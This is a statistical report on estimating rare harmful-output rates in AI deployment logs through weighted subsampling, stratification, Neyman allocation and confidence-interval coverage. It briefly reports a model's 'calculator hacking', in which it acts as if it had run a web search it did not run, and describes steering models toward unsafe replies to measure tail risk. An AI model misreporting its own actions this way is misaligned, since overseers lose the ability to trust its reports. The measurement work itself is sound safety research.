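# Estimating rare harmful-output rates from deployment logs: leverage-score and other weighted subsampling, confidence intervals, and when the bootstrap undercovers

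## Rare failures, large logs and the terms needed to measure them

A deployment log is the full set of outputs that an AI model produced for real users over a stated period. A few of these outputs will be harmful, such as replies that encouraged a suicidal user or explained how to make a poison. Developers of large language models can use the logs to estimate what share of outputs are harmful and under what conditions harmful outputs become more common. Nobody can carefully read millions of outputs, so developers have to rely on a sample, but ordinary sampling works poorly when harmful outputs are very rare.

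A *record* is one unit of the log, here a single reply by the model. A *failure* is a record that meets the written definition of a harmful output, and the *failure rate* is the share of records in the log that are failures. A *label* marks a record as a failure or not, according to whatever method the developer treats as correct.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour so unlikely that testers almost never see it will turn up regularly once the public uses a model. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means a thousand harmful replies in ten million. That order of magnitude is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* put messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.01%, although that figure counts signs of distress in users, not harmful replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating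 deployment* (2026) used logs of more than a million conversations.

### What a label costs

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid about 8.3 cents per human label and 0.1 cent per language-model label to have German TikTok comments checked for hostility towards immigrants. At those prices, ten million labels would cost about $830,000 by hand and about $10,000 by machine. But the median comment was 14 words long. A chatbot's reply can run to several hundred words, makes sense only with the conversation before it, and may need a chemist or a clinician to judge it, so human labels for a deployment log probably cost a good deal more. Hakimi and colleagues also note that this kind of work can harm annotators psychologically.

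A *judge*, a language model that labels records automatically, may be cheap enough to run on every record, but its errors matter more when failures are rare. In a log of ten million turns with 1,000 real failures, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless turn in a thousand would flag about 10,000 harmless turns. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) treats the choice between a cheap, often inaccurate rater and an expensive, more accurate one as a budgeting problem. For now, we assume that labels are correct and that the developer can afford only a few.

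### An invented log

The rest of this report uses one invented example, with fixed numbers so that methods can be compared on the same problem. The log holds 10,000,000 turns, of which 1,000 are failures. The developer can pay for 20,000 labels, enough to label one turn in every 500.

The developer also has a *risk score*, an easily computed number for every record, perhaps from a small classifier. The developer uses the score to choose which records to label, never as the label itself. The score marks 100,000 turns as high-risk. The developer knows the length of each conversation independently of any score, and 10,000 of the turns come from very long conversations.

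| Part of the log | Turns | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| High-risk by score | 100,000 | 800 | 1 in 125 |
| All other scores | 9,900,000 | 200 | 1 in 49,500 |
| Very long conversations | 10,000 | 20 | 1 in 500 |
| All other conversations | 9,990,000 | 980 | about 1 in 10,200 |

The two middle rows divide the log by score, and the last two divide the same log by length. A real developer would see the column of turns but would have to estimate the column of failures.

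*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published system to this set-up, which is used at the image-sharing platform Pinterest. The system uses risk scores to help choose a fresh sample every day, but not to judge whether the sampled content breaks the rules. It measures how often users view forbidden content rather than how often a model writes it. Much of the relevant experience comes from content moderation, and most of the theory comes from survey statistics and epidemiology.

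### What a uniform sample buys

The obvious plan is to draw 20,000 turns completely at random, so that every turn has the same chance of selection. That chance is the record's *inclusion probability*, here 20,000 / 10,000,000, or 1 in 500. A record's *weight* is one divided by its inclusion probability, here 500. Yang and Laven (2021), in *Design-Based Approach for Analysing Survey Data in Veterinary Research*, recommend reading the weight as the number of animals in the population that a sampled animal represents, and the same reading works for turns in a log. To estimate the total number of failures, add up the weights of the failures in the sample:

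estimated total = sum of (weight × label), with label = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Dividing the estimated total by 10,000,000 gives an estimated failure rate. Survey statisticians call this method of estimating the total the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples that could have been drawn equals the true total, but the estimate from any single sample can still be far from the true total.

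The sample contains 20,000 × 1/10,000 = 2 failures on average. The actual count roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. Each sampled failure adds 500 to the estimate, so the estimate is always a multiple of 500.

| Failures in the sample | Chance | Estimated total (truth: 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 500 |
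| 2 | 27.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 1,500 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 2,000 |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 2,500 or more |

In about 13.5% of samples, the developer pays for 20,000 labels and finds no failures. In nearly three-quarters of all samples, the estimate is wrong by at least half the true total.

The *standard error* measures this spread as the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples. A Poisson count with mean 2 has a standard deviation of √2, and multiplying by 500 gives a standard error of about 707 failures. The exact formula in Yang and Laven also corrects for the fraction of the population sampled, but with one turn in 500 sampled, this lowers the standard error by less than one failure.

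Precision depends far more on the number of failures in the sample than on the number of labels. With *k* failures expected, the standard error is about 1/√*k* of the true total, or 71% for *k* = 2. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) gives a rule from YouTube's moderation work that keeping relative error to 20% or less takes roughly 100 positive labels. This fits a 95% margin of error, since 1.96/√100 is 19.6%. A uniform sample of the invented log would need a million labels to reach 100 failures, which is fifty times the budget.

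Most of the 20,000 labels are wasted on turns that rarely fail. About 200 labels fall on high-risk turns and yield an average of 1.6 failures, while the other 19,800 yield 0.4.

Liu reports that, for YouTube's more rarely violated policies, most uniform samples contained no violating video. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem at Facebook, which had machine scores for billions of items but only about a thousand new labels per policy per day. Violation rates were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so there could be many days without a violating label, even though Facebook chose the items to label with some care.

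### Known chances, unequal chances

If most failures are among the high-risk turns, sampling only those turns will find more of them. A random 20,000 of the 100,000 high-risk turns would contain 160 failures on average, eighty times as many as the uniform sample. But the raw share of failures in that sample, 0.8%, is also eighty times the true rate. Weighting corrects most of this error. Each sampled turn has an inclusion probability of 1 in 5 and so gets a weight of 5, which gives an estimated total of 160 × 5 = 800 failures. No weight can recover the remaining 200, because the turns that contain them had no chance of selection.

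The developer may favour some records heavily when sampling, provided that every record in the log has some chance of being selected and the developer knows that chance. Statisticians call this *probability sampling*. Weights based on the known chances can correct for the uneven selection, but they can't be calculated for a collection of user complaints or flagged conversations, where nobody knows how likely each record was to be included.

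### Intervals and coverage

An estimate of 1,000 failures means little without some indication of how far off it might be, usually given as a range called a *confidence interval*. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, following the statistician Jerzy Neyman, defines a 95% interval as one from a procedure that has a 95% probability, in repeated sampling, of containing the true value, whatever that value is. The 95% describes the procedure, so it is not the chance that a particular interval contains the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists that misreading among the common errors, and adds that even the correct reading holds only if all the assumptions behind the interval are correct.

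*Coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. An interval *undercovers* when its coverage falls below the stated level. For the uniform sample, the textbook 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above, with the standard error estimated from the sample. If the sample contains two failures, the interval runs from about −386 to 2,386, even though the number of failures can't be negative. If it contains none, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0 and misses the true total. Over all possible samples, the interval contains the true total about 86% of the time instead of the stated 95%.

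The *bootstrap*, a popular alternative, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the original sample and recomputing the estimate for each one. Its confidence intervals can also undercover when a few records largely determine the estimate.

### Measuring what makes failures more common

In the invented log, turns from very long conversations fail at a rate of 1 in 500, about twenty times the rate elsewhere. *Logistic regression* is the standard way to estimate such a difference when the outcome is yes or no, and it can handle several conditions at once. It works with *odds*, the probability *p* of a failure divided by the probability of no failure. With one condition, the model is

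ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *βx*,

where ln is the natural logarithm and *x* is 1 for a turn from a very long conversation and 0 for any other. The number *α* sets the baseline. The *coefficient* *β* is the change in the log odds when the condition holds, and raising *e* to the power *β* turns it into an *odds ratio*, the odds with the condition divided by the odds without it. Sidebotham and Jones (2026), in *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*, work through a simulated set of heart-surgery patients in which the coefficient for age is 0.05, so that each extra year multiplies the odds of death by *e*^0.05, or about 1.05.

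In the whole invented log, the odds of failure are 20/9,980 in very long conversations and 980/9,989,020 elsewhere. The odds ratio is about 20.4, so *β* is about 3.02, and *α* is about −9.23. The ratio of the two failure rates is also about 20.4 because failures are rare. *A simple method for estimating relative risk using logistic regression* explains that the odds ratio closely approximates the ratio of risks when the outcome is rare and overstates an increase in risk when it is common. Neither ratio proves that length causes failures, because people who talk to a chatbot for hours may also ask it for different things.

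A uniform sample is nearly useless for this purpose. It would include about 20 turns from very long conversations, with an average of 0.04 failures among them. About 96% of samples would have no failures in those turns, so the estimated odds ratio would be zero, or undefined if the sample had no failures at all. If a sample did include one, along with the usual two failures elsewhere, the estimate would be around 500. Sidebotham and Jones cite a rule of thumb of at least 10 to 15 events (here, failures) per explanatory variable, but the whole sample would have about two.

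Rarity limits the precision of regression estimates in general. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied wars between pairs of countries, with 1,042 cases in 303,814 observations, and argued that the wars provided far more information than the peaceful pairs. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a version of this for data sets that grow while their events become rarer. In that setting, the precision of the estimated coefficients improves with the number of events rather than the number of records.

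A record's *leverage score* measures how much its outcome can affect a regression fit. The score is computed from the record's features alone, and records with unusual features, such as the few from very long conversations, tend to have high scores.

### Two meanings of uncertainty

Suppose the developer somehow labelled all ten million turns correctly. Would any uncertainty remain about the odds ratio of 20.4?

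*Design-based* inference treats the log, including its failures, as fixed. The only randomness comes from which records are sampled, so none remains once every record is labelled. *Model-based* inference treats the outcomes as random draws from a model, so the same users and prompts could have produced somewhat different failures. The log is then one sample of how the system behaves, and the 20 failures in very long conversations might as easily have been 15 or 26. Even when every record is labelled, the standard model-based formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 32 for the odds ratio.

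Yang and Laven favour the design-based approach for questions about a particular finite population, such as the share of cows in one herd with a disease, because it needs no assumption about how the outcomes arose, and a wrong model can bias the answer. This argument applies well to a question like "how many harmful replies did we send in March?" but less well to "do long conversations make this model more dangerous?", which is about the system in general, including conversations it has not had yet. A developer answering the second question has to allow for randomness both in which logged conversations were labelled and in the log itself, since its contents are partly due to chance.

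The developer therefore has 20,000 labels for two tasks. The first is to estimate the overall failure rate, with a confidence interval that contains the true rate as often as it should. The second is to estimate how much a condition such as conversation length raises that rate.

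## Defining the failure rate and checking that the log can answer

Before drawing a sample, a developer has to decide whether the failure rate's denominator counts turns, conversations or people, which dates and which model it covers, and what traffic it leaves out. With different denominators, two teams could use the same log, agree on every label and still publish rates that differ twentyfold.

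### Turns, conversations and users

Suppose the 10,000,000 turns in the invented log came from 2,000,000 conversations with 500,000 users. The 1,000 failed turns might be spread across 1,000 users, with one each, or concentrated in 50 users who each had two conversations with ten failed turns.

| | Scattered | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 1,000 | 100 |
| Users with a failure | 1,000 | 50 |
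| Failures per turn | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Conversations affected | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Users affected | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |

The rate per turn is the same in both cases, but twenty times as many people received a harmful reply in the first. Confidence intervals are also wider when failures are concentrated in a few users, because 20 failures from one user usually carry less information than 20 from different users.

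Published figures also depend on the unit. The heise news story *ChatGPT*, about the OpenAI figures mentioned earlier, reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of weekly users, a sevenfold difference.

The best unit to count depends on the question. A developer can count turns to learn how often the model misbehaves, or users to learn how many people it may have hurt. Conversations are a better unit when harm builds up gradually, as when a model encourages a delusion over fifty replies, none of which would meet the definition alone. Pinterest counts views, so a forbidden image that a million people see matters more than one that nobody sees. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so counting views would give nearly the same answer as counting turns unless users publish what the model writes.

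The sampling has to match the unit of the failure rate. If you sample turns at random, a 50-turn conversation is ten times as likely as a five-turn one to supply any given record. If you sample conversations at random and take one turn from each, long and short conversations count equally. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used the second design on a public collection of chats, grading only a new final reply in each conversation. The choice may have made little difference there, since about two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages.

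A rate per user also requires a log that links conversations to users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but privacy restrictions limited them to analyzing each conversation on its own. They could not tell how many people were affected, or whether a problem in one conversation continued in the next.

### Dates, model versions and missing traffic

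A phrase like "our traffic" can exclude many conversations. For example, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, traffic from employees and ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and all traffic from the API and the coding tool Codex.

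Williams and colleagues say that their rates best represent this filtered traffic. The exclusions don't bias the rates for that traffic, but they can bias an estimate for the whole product. People with something to hide might well prefer Temporary Chats, and analyzing the remaining conversations can't show whether those people get more harmful replies.

The failure rate also varies between model versions. Williams and colleagues found hateful content in 11.4 of every 100,000 turns from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. Pooling all four would give an average that depends on how much people used each one. The Claude study pooled several models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling about 62% of conversations, Haiku 4.5 about 22% and Opus 4.5 about 13%. Its rates therefore describe what Claude's users encountered in one week of December 2025 rather than any particular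 model.

A model's failure rate varies over time. For a typical category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation between weeks of one model's deployment than between one model and the next. For the categories that varied most, the change of model mattered more. They caution that OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. Whatever the cause, a developer who samples one convenient week should report a rate for that week only.

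### This log or future use

Even a carefully defined failure rate describes only past behaviour. The OpenAI study tested how well old logs predict new behaviour.

The researchers drew user messages uniformly at random from an earlier model's log. For each message, they deleted everything after it in the conversation and had the new model write the next reply. A language-model judge graded only this reply, checking for 20 categories of misbehaviour. The judge's errors affect all the rates. After the new model's release, the same judge graded a sample of real traffic, so the researchers could compare the forecast rates with the observed ones. They added half a case to each count (Jeffreys smoothing) so that a category with no cases in the sample would not get a rate of zero.

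OpenAI reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If the forecast used about 200,000 conversations, the size of the sample from the preceding model, then 1.7 per 100,000 represents three or four cases. The upper end of a 95% interval around such a count would be only about 5 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the change in what users were asking would have put forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5. An interval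 calculated from the sample would not have accounted for either source of error.

On the study's main measure of accuracy, simulation was no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same failure rate as GPT-5.2. But simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. So last month's failure rate may be a decent guide to next month's if little changes, but developers often want a forecast because something is about to change.

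Older or less similar logs give less accurate estimates. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll used the same public data and found errors about 37 times larger in six categories linked to tool use and longer tasks than in the others. WildChat contains few conversations in those six categories.

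The invented log avoids most of these complications. It contains every turn that one model version produced in one month, and the first claim concerns only that month. To extend the claim to later use, we would need to argue separately that later conversations will be similar.

### Records that a screen removes

Developers often run a filter that takes little compute first and examine only what it passes. In the Claude study, Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements and personal decisions to the model. They drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from a week of consumer traffic. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened them for relevance and passed 110,233, or 7.35%. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated only those.

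Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of all conversations. About 720 conversations (0.048%) contained signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. The 95% confidence interval for this second rate is 0.045% to 0.052%, calculated with the Wilson method, which suits small proportions.

The larger model never rated conversations that the screen rejected. Their inclusion probability was zero, so weighting can't recover them, just as it couldn't recover the 200 failures missed by sampling only high-risk turns. The reported rates in effect treat all of the roughly 1.39 million rejected conversations as harmless.

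Sharma and colleagues tested the screen on 5,000 other conversations by having the larger model rate all of them. The screen rejected 11.7% of those rated moderately or severely distorting. If it missed the same share of conversations in which users adopted false beliefs, the corrected rate would be 0.048% / 0.883, or about 0.054%, which is above the published interval. The interval reflects random variation in which 1.5 million conversations were drawn, but the screen would tend to miss the same kinds of conversation in every draw. A larger sample would therefore narrow the interval without correcting the error.

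The true loss could be larger or smaller than 11.7%. The 5,000 test conversations came from users who chose to rate a reply with a thumbs up or down, and the screen rejected 78.4% of those conversations, compared with 92.65% of ordinary traffic. The screen was also less likely to reject serious cases than mild ones. It deliberately removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the study's rates do not cover people who set out to misuse Claude.

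The remedy is to label a random sample of the rejected records, which gives each of them a small but known chance of inclusion. This can require many labels, because a good screen rejects very few failures. If we labelled 10,000 of the rejected Claude conversations and found no false beliefs, the rate among rejected conversations could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. At that rate, the screen would have missed about 420 conversations, more than half as many as the study found.

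Data retention can have a similar effect. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that period. But nobody knows how likely each conversation was to receive a rating, and the researchers could not rule out that the mix of users leaving ratings had changed.

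### Whether the log holds enough failures

Careful sampling can find more of the failures in a log for the same money, but it can't add any. If each record fails independently with probability *p*, a log of *N* records will contain *Np* failures on average, and the chance that it contains none is about *e*^(−*Np*). For a log of a million conversations:

| Underlying failure rate | Expected failures in the log | Chance of none |
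|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 333,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

The last row is Williams and colleagues' example of a catastrophic failure that their method would probably miss. A developer who labelled all million conversations perfectly would still have a 90% chance of finding no failures. The failure rate in that log would then be exactly zero, but it would be a poor guide to future use, because a log of that size with no failures is consistent with an underlying rate of up to about 3 in a million.

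Having a few failures in the log helps only slightly. If there were three, the developer would know the log's failure rate exactly but could narrow the underlying rate only to between about 0.6 and 8.8 per million.

Williams and colleagues set a stricter requirement for finding new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their auditing process would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled items. To have a 99.5% chance of occurring at least ten times, a behaviour must occur about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, a rate of roughly 1 in 35,000. For known behaviours, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

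A developer has to make this check before knowing how many failures there are, but the previous month's rate or a small pilot can give a rough idea. In the invented log, labelling 2,000 random turns from the 100,000 high-risk ones would use a tenth of the budget and find about 16 failures. Each labelled turn represents 50, so the high-risk group probably contains around 800 failures, which is plenty for estimating an overall rate. If the pilot found none, failures might be extremely rare, or the risk score might be useless.

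Regression needs a separate check for each condition. The invented log has 20 failures in very long conversations, and that number limits how much anyone can learn about the underlying effect of length, even if the developer labels many more of the other turns.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could estimate rarer risks by favouring risky conversations and correcting for the bias. This works when the failures are in the available records but hard to find.

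### Generating new replies to the same prompts

A stored log contains one reply to each prompt, but a developer who still has the model can generate more. Several methods from 2026 generate replies in a way that makes harmful ones more frequent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model will respond harmfully to a given prompt.

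They first create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which pushes it away from refusing. They then draw *k* replies from the unsafe version and calculate

estimated probability = (1/*k*) × sum of (*p*/*q* × label),

where *p* is the probability of that exact reply under the original model, *q* is its probability under the unsafe one, and the label is 1 if the reply is harmful. A harmful reply that the unsafe version is 50 times as likely to write counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The ratio *p*/*q* does the same job as a sampling weight, and it too requires that every reply the original model could give has some chance of appearing.

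In tests by Angell and colleagues, this technique, called *importance sampling*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling for similar accuracy. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 replies from the original model would usually contain no harmful ones. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter the model's weights instead and test events as rare as one in a billion. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged but use more computation on partial replies that seem likely to end in failure.

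All three methods estimate the chance of failure for a fixed prompt, but a log's failure rate also depends on which wordings users chose and how often. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safety training. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, one rewording of a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700.

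Other work varies the prompts instead. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) builds on Wu and Hilton's method for estimating how often random inputs make a model choose a particular next word or word fragment. Its inputs come from a specified probability distribution rather than from logged user prompts.

In principle, a developer could connect the two quantities by taking a random sample of logged prompts, estimating the chance of a harmful reply to each and averaging the results. The average would be the failure rate to expect if the model answered the same prompts again. To count the harmful replies users received, the developer would still have to label replies from the log. Angell and colleagues used small, fixed sets of test prompts and left estimates for realistic everyday prompts to future work.

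## Drawing a weighted sample and estimating the overall rate

The uniform sample of 20,000 turns had a standard error of 707 failures, against a true total of 1,000. Labelling risky turns more often than others can cut that error nearly in half for the same money. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give every record in the log a risk score. A record without one needs a default, such as the median score, so that it stays eligible.
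2. Turn the scores into inclusion probabilities that add up to the number of labels the developer can afford. None of them may be zero.
3. Draw the sample, and store each drawn record's inclusion probability with it.
4. Label every record in the sample.
5. Multiply each label by its weight, add up the results and divide by the number of records in the log.

A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the weights come from sampling probabilities that the developer set and therefore knows. Skipping records that are hard to label would bias the estimate, since nobody knows how likely each record was to be skipped.

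### Three estimators

Write *y* for a record's label, *π* for its inclusion probability, and *I* for a number that is 1 if the record is drawn and 0 if it isn't. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is the sum of *I* × *y*/*π* over the whole log. Over repeated samples *I* averages *π*, so

average estimate = sum of (*π* × *y*/*π*)
= sum of *y*, which is the true total.

The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is for sampling with replacement, where the same record can come up twice. If *p* is a record's chance of selection on each of *n* draws, the estimated total is

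(1/*n*) × sum over draws of (*y*/*p*).

Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives an example that draws twice, with replacement, from three farms. The Hansen–Hurwitz and Horvitz–Thompson estimators both average 42, the true amount of wheat, but Hansen–Hurwitz has a variance of 34.7 and Horvitz–Thompson, which counts a farm only once even if both draws land on it, has a variance of 146.5. When the sample is a small part of a large log, repeats are uncommon and the two estimators give almost the same answer. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses Hansen–Hurwitz as an approximation for Pinterest samples drawn without replacement.

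The Hájek, or ratio, estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the known size of the log:

estimated rate = sum of (*y*/*π*) / sum of (1/*π*), over the sampled records.

The Hájek estimator is slightly biased in small samples but often varies less than the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, give an example with ten units that all have the value 1, one of which has an inclusion probability of 1 in 100,000. If that unit is drawn, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average jumps from around 1 to around 10,000. The Hájek estimate stays at 1 because the unit's huge weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator. *Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator*, in the R sampling package's documentation, lists three situations that usually favour Hájek: the values are all close to their average,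 the sample size is random, or the inclusion probabilities have little or no positive relation to the values. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) cautions that Hájek isn't guaranteed to do better.

An estimator with lower error doesn't always give better confidence intervals. *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026) found that Hájek's errors were about half as large as Horvitz–Thompson's on financial market data. But in one setting, with 5% of the Hong Kong data kept, Hájek's intervals contained the true value 84.9% of the time, compared with 91.5% for Horvitz–Thompson's.

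When failures are rare and the weights are moderate, the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators give almost the same rate. Nearly every sampled record is harmless and has a label of zero, so its weight affects only Hájek's denominator, which in a large sample is usually within a percent or so of the true size of the log. Since the developer knows that size, Horvitz–Thompson is the natural default. Hájek is useful for a subgroup whose size nobody has counted, such as conversations about medication, because it estimates both the number of failures and the subgroup's size from the sample.

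### Splitting the log into strata

The simplest way to use a risk score is to divide the log into groups (*strata*) by score and draw a separate random sample of fixed size from each. Every record in a stratum then has the same weight, which is the stratum's size divided by its number of labeled records.

Suppose the developer labels 10,000 of the 100,000 high-risk turns and 10,000 of the other 9,900,000. High-risk turns get a weight of 10 and low-risk turns a weight of 990. On average, the sample will contain 80 high-risk failures, which represent 800, and 0.2 low-risk failures, which represent the other 200.

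To find the standard error, let *N* be the size of a stratum, *n* its number of labels and *S* the standard deviation of its labels, which for a failure rate *r* is √(*r*(1 − *r*)). Leaving out the correction for the share of the stratum sampled, which changes the results below by about one failure, the variance of the estimated total is

sum over strata of (*N* × *S*)² / *n*.

The high-risk stratum contributes about 7,900 to the variance and the low-risk stratum about 198,000. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 454 failures. That is well below 707, but 96% of the remaining variance comes from the low-risk stratum, which has only a fifth of the failures.

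This happens because about 82% of samples contain no low-risk failures, which leaves the estimate near 800. About 17% contain exactly one, which adds 990 and raises the estimate to around 1,790. The average across samples is correct, but an individual estimate is rarely close to 1,000.

### Neyman allocation

An even split is therefore not the best one. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give a formula for how much one extra label in a stratum reduces the variance:

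(*N* × *S*)² / (*n* × (*n* + 1)).

With 10,000 labels in each stratum, one more high-risk label would lower the variance by about 0.8, and one more low-risk label by about 19.8. The developer should keep moving labels to the low-risk stratum until the two gains are equal. At that point *N* × *S* / *n* is practically the same in both strata, so

number of labels is proportional to *N* × *S*.

Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, after Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*.

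In the invented log, *S* is about 0.089 for high-risk turns and 0.0045 for low-risk turns. Multiplying each value by the number of turns in its group gives about 8,900 and 44,500. So about 83% of the labels, or 16,664, go to the low-risk turns, which hardly ever fail. This allocation lowers the standard error to about 378.

| Labels, high-risk / low-risk | Weights | Expected failures in sample | Standard error |
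|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 / 19,800 (uniform) | 500 / 500 | 1.6 / 0.4 | 707 |
| 3,336 / 16,664 (Neyman) | 30 / 594 | 27 / 0.34 | 378 |
| 10,000 / 10,000 | 10 / 990 | 80 / 0.20 | 454 |
| 16,000 / 4,000 | 6.25 / 2,475 | 128 / 0.08 | 707 |
| 19,010 / 990 | 5.3 / 10,000 | 152 / 0.02 | 1,416 |

The Neyman sample is more precise than the even split, even though it contains only a third as many failures. With equal weights, precision depends on the number of failures found, but with unequal weights it also depends on which failures they are. Once the sample has dozens of high-risk failures, another adds little information. A low-risk failure carries a weight in the hundreds or thousands, so whether the sample includes one can change the estimate more than all the high-risk labels combined. Labeling more low-risk turns reduces that weight and makes finding such a failure less a matter of chance.

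The last row shows why a probability floor can't be too close to zero. An inclusion probability of 1 in 10,000 for low-risk turns keeps the estimate unbiased, but the standard error is twice that of a uniform sample. For samples already drawn, Zong, Zhu and Zou (2018), in *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling*, propose replacing the smallest inclusion probabilities with a larger threshold value when calculating the weights. This makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias. If the developer drew low-risk turns at 1 in 10,000 but weighted them as if at 1 in 1,000, the estimate would average 820 instead of 1,000. A floor set before the draw avoids that bias because it changes the actual inclusion probabilities.

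If the developer used all 20,000 labels on high-risk turns, the estimate would again average 800, with a standard error of about 56. Its typical error, counting the bias, would be about 208, well below the 378 under Neyman allocation. But the developer would have no way of knowing that the bias was 200. If the low-risk stratum held 2,000 failures, the estimate would still be about 800, whereas the Neyman sample would include three or four of those failures on average. A developer who only wants to track failures of a known kind might reasonably accept the bias, but the bias seems hard to justify in a claim about how often a model does harm.

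A better risk score would reduce the standard error more than any reallocation of the sample. If the high-risk stratum contained 950 of the 1,000 failures, Neyman allocation would give a standard error of about 226.

Labels may also cost more in one stratum than another, for instance if high-risk turns need a clinician. *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949) gives a method for choosing the sampling probabilities that minimise variance at a fixed cost. For strata, the number of labels should be proportional to *N* × *S* / √(cost per label). If high-risk labels cost four times as much as the others, the ratio of high-risk to other labels should be half what it would be if the costs were equal.

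### Choosing the split without knowing the answer

Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the developer is trying to estimate. Estimating them from a small pilot sample can badly misallocate labels when failures are rare. A pilot of 2,000 low-risk turns has a 96% chance of containing no failures. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would allot no further labels to the low-risk stratum, which should get most of them.

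Yamin's *When and How to Pilot* (2026) analyses the same problem in experiments that divide people between treatment and control groups. For any finite pilot, the loss of precision from relying on the estimated standard deviations has no upper limit. Setting a minimum share for each group prevents the worst outcomes, but Yamin shows that no single minimum works well in all cases. Cai and Rafi's *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) had already shown that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less precise than an even split, even if the main experiment is large.

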